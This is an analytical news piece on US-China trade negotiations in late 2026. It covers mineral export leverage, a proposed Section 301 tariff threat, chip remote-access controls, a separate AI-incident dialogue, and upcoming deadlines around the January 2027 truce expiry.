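China's strongest leverage is its mineral exports. Carmakers, chipmakers and others depend on China for rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals, and Beijing can slow deliveries without formally breaking the truce. Beijing also had to decide whether to extend its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China Money Network reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November, more than a month before the truce.

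George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that agricultural trade was more straightforward than AI and chip export controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. Trump also had a domestic reason to want farm purchases, because Republicans had just lost ground in farm states in the midterm elections. A deal limited to soybeans, tariffs and minerals would therefore suit him well enough, and he has said he would not mind if no chips went to China.

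If chips do enter a deal, the most likely arrangement is probably that the United States holds off on further chip controls and China keeps exporting its minerals. This would resemble their 2025 agreement and match what Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks Beijing most needs. She told China Money Network that China had to "stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team before he and Xi next met. In her account, Chinese officials blame the latest controls on divisions within the administration, which gives Xi a reason to protect his relationship with Trump.

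A pause of this kind would let both sides keep to what they said in November. Trump could keep selling China only older chips, and Beijing could claim to have limited the controls without asking to buy any chips. The weakness is that the officials who wanted the remote access rule would have to accept a limit on the next one.

### The tariff plan of late November

Five days after Trump's press conference, on 25 November, a Bloomberg reporter told Guo that the United States was about to announce tariffs on goods from China and several other economies. It had announced them by Guo's briefing the next day. According to Bloomberg's question in the Chinese Foreign Ministry transcript, the rate on Chinese imports would rise to 20%, and could double to 40% if talks between the two countries failed.

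A 30 November news alert from the customs broker V. Alexander, which appears alongside Walczyk's *U.S. & China Trade Talks* (2025), lists the tariffs as a Section 301 proposal covering 14 economies. Section 301, a trade law, allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The alleged practice here is industrial overcapacity, which means building more factories than the market needs and selling the surplus goods abroad.

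The 20% rate stays within the limit the two sides had already agreed on, but the threat of 40% could affect the talks because it raises the cost to China of letting the truce lapse in January. The threat also gives Washington a way to press for minerals and farm purchases without offering anything on chips.

Guo's reply was mild. On the 25th, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, he said that tariff wars "serve no one's interests", denied that China had an overcapacity problem and called for consultation "on the basis of equality, mutual respect and mutual benefit". On the 26th, after the 40% figure became public, he repeated almost all of this and added that China would "continue doing what is necessary to defend its legitimate rights and interests", but did not say what that might involve.

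He had given a similar warning about the remote access rule on 17 November, but that time he also accused the United States of economic coercion. The difference makes sense if Beijing regards the tariffs as a move in a negotiation it wants to continue. Beijing had already accepted the 20% rate, while the chip rule was new.

Guo asked for consultation on tariffs, but on 23 November he would not say whether the two sides were discussing chip purchases. This suggests that the ministry felt able to acknowledge trade talks but either felt unable to acknowledge chip purchases or preferred to leave them to others. It does not prove that there were no discussions about chips.

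### The separate dialogue on AI

Reports that the two countries are "talking about AI" often don't show whether they are discussing chips. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Yonhap reported. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) treats the channel as separate from the trade talks, which were still going on. In Shenzhen Xi again called for the two countries to work together against AI's security risks, and Bessent described the agreement on military decisions.

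These talks concern how each country uses AI and how it would warn the other of an accident. They could succeed without changing what Nvidia may sell. Bessent's comment that the New York talks focused on "trade and AI" is poor evidence that he and He Lifeng discussed chips, since they were preparing the AI agreement their leaders announced a few days later.

The term "super intelligence" adds to the confusion because it now covers both an area in which the two governments want to cooperate and one in which the United States is restricting China. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", and BIS put "Super Intelligence Technology" in the title of its press release on remote access to chips. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump uses the new term, but Xi still speaks of AI.

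Xi has come close to linking AI safety talks with chip controls. In September he said that China and the United States should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI, according to China's Foreign Ministry. Chip controls are an obvious example of guarding against each other. But he went straight on to discuss AI's risks and misuse, and did not make cooperation on safety depend on access to chips. If he did, the AI dialogue would become part of the bargaining too, and each government would have to decide whether to risk an emergency channel over exports.

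### Where matters stood in early December

By 5 December the truce was still due to run until 10 January, and the new tariffs were a proposal with a threat attached. Trump had spent the previous two weeks discussing when Blackwell might be old enough to sell, but he had not presented it as an offer to Beijing. The next dates are close together:

- In December 2026 Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of the year and probably their last before the truce expires.

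- On 10 January 2027 the truce ends unless they extend or replace it.

- On 19 January the comment period on the remote access rule closes.

- On 17 February overseas data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must have licences.

The truce ends before BIS has to decide how strictly to apply the rule to those data centres. Trump could therefore still offer leniency on chips in a January deal, even if he and Xi have not yet discussed it.
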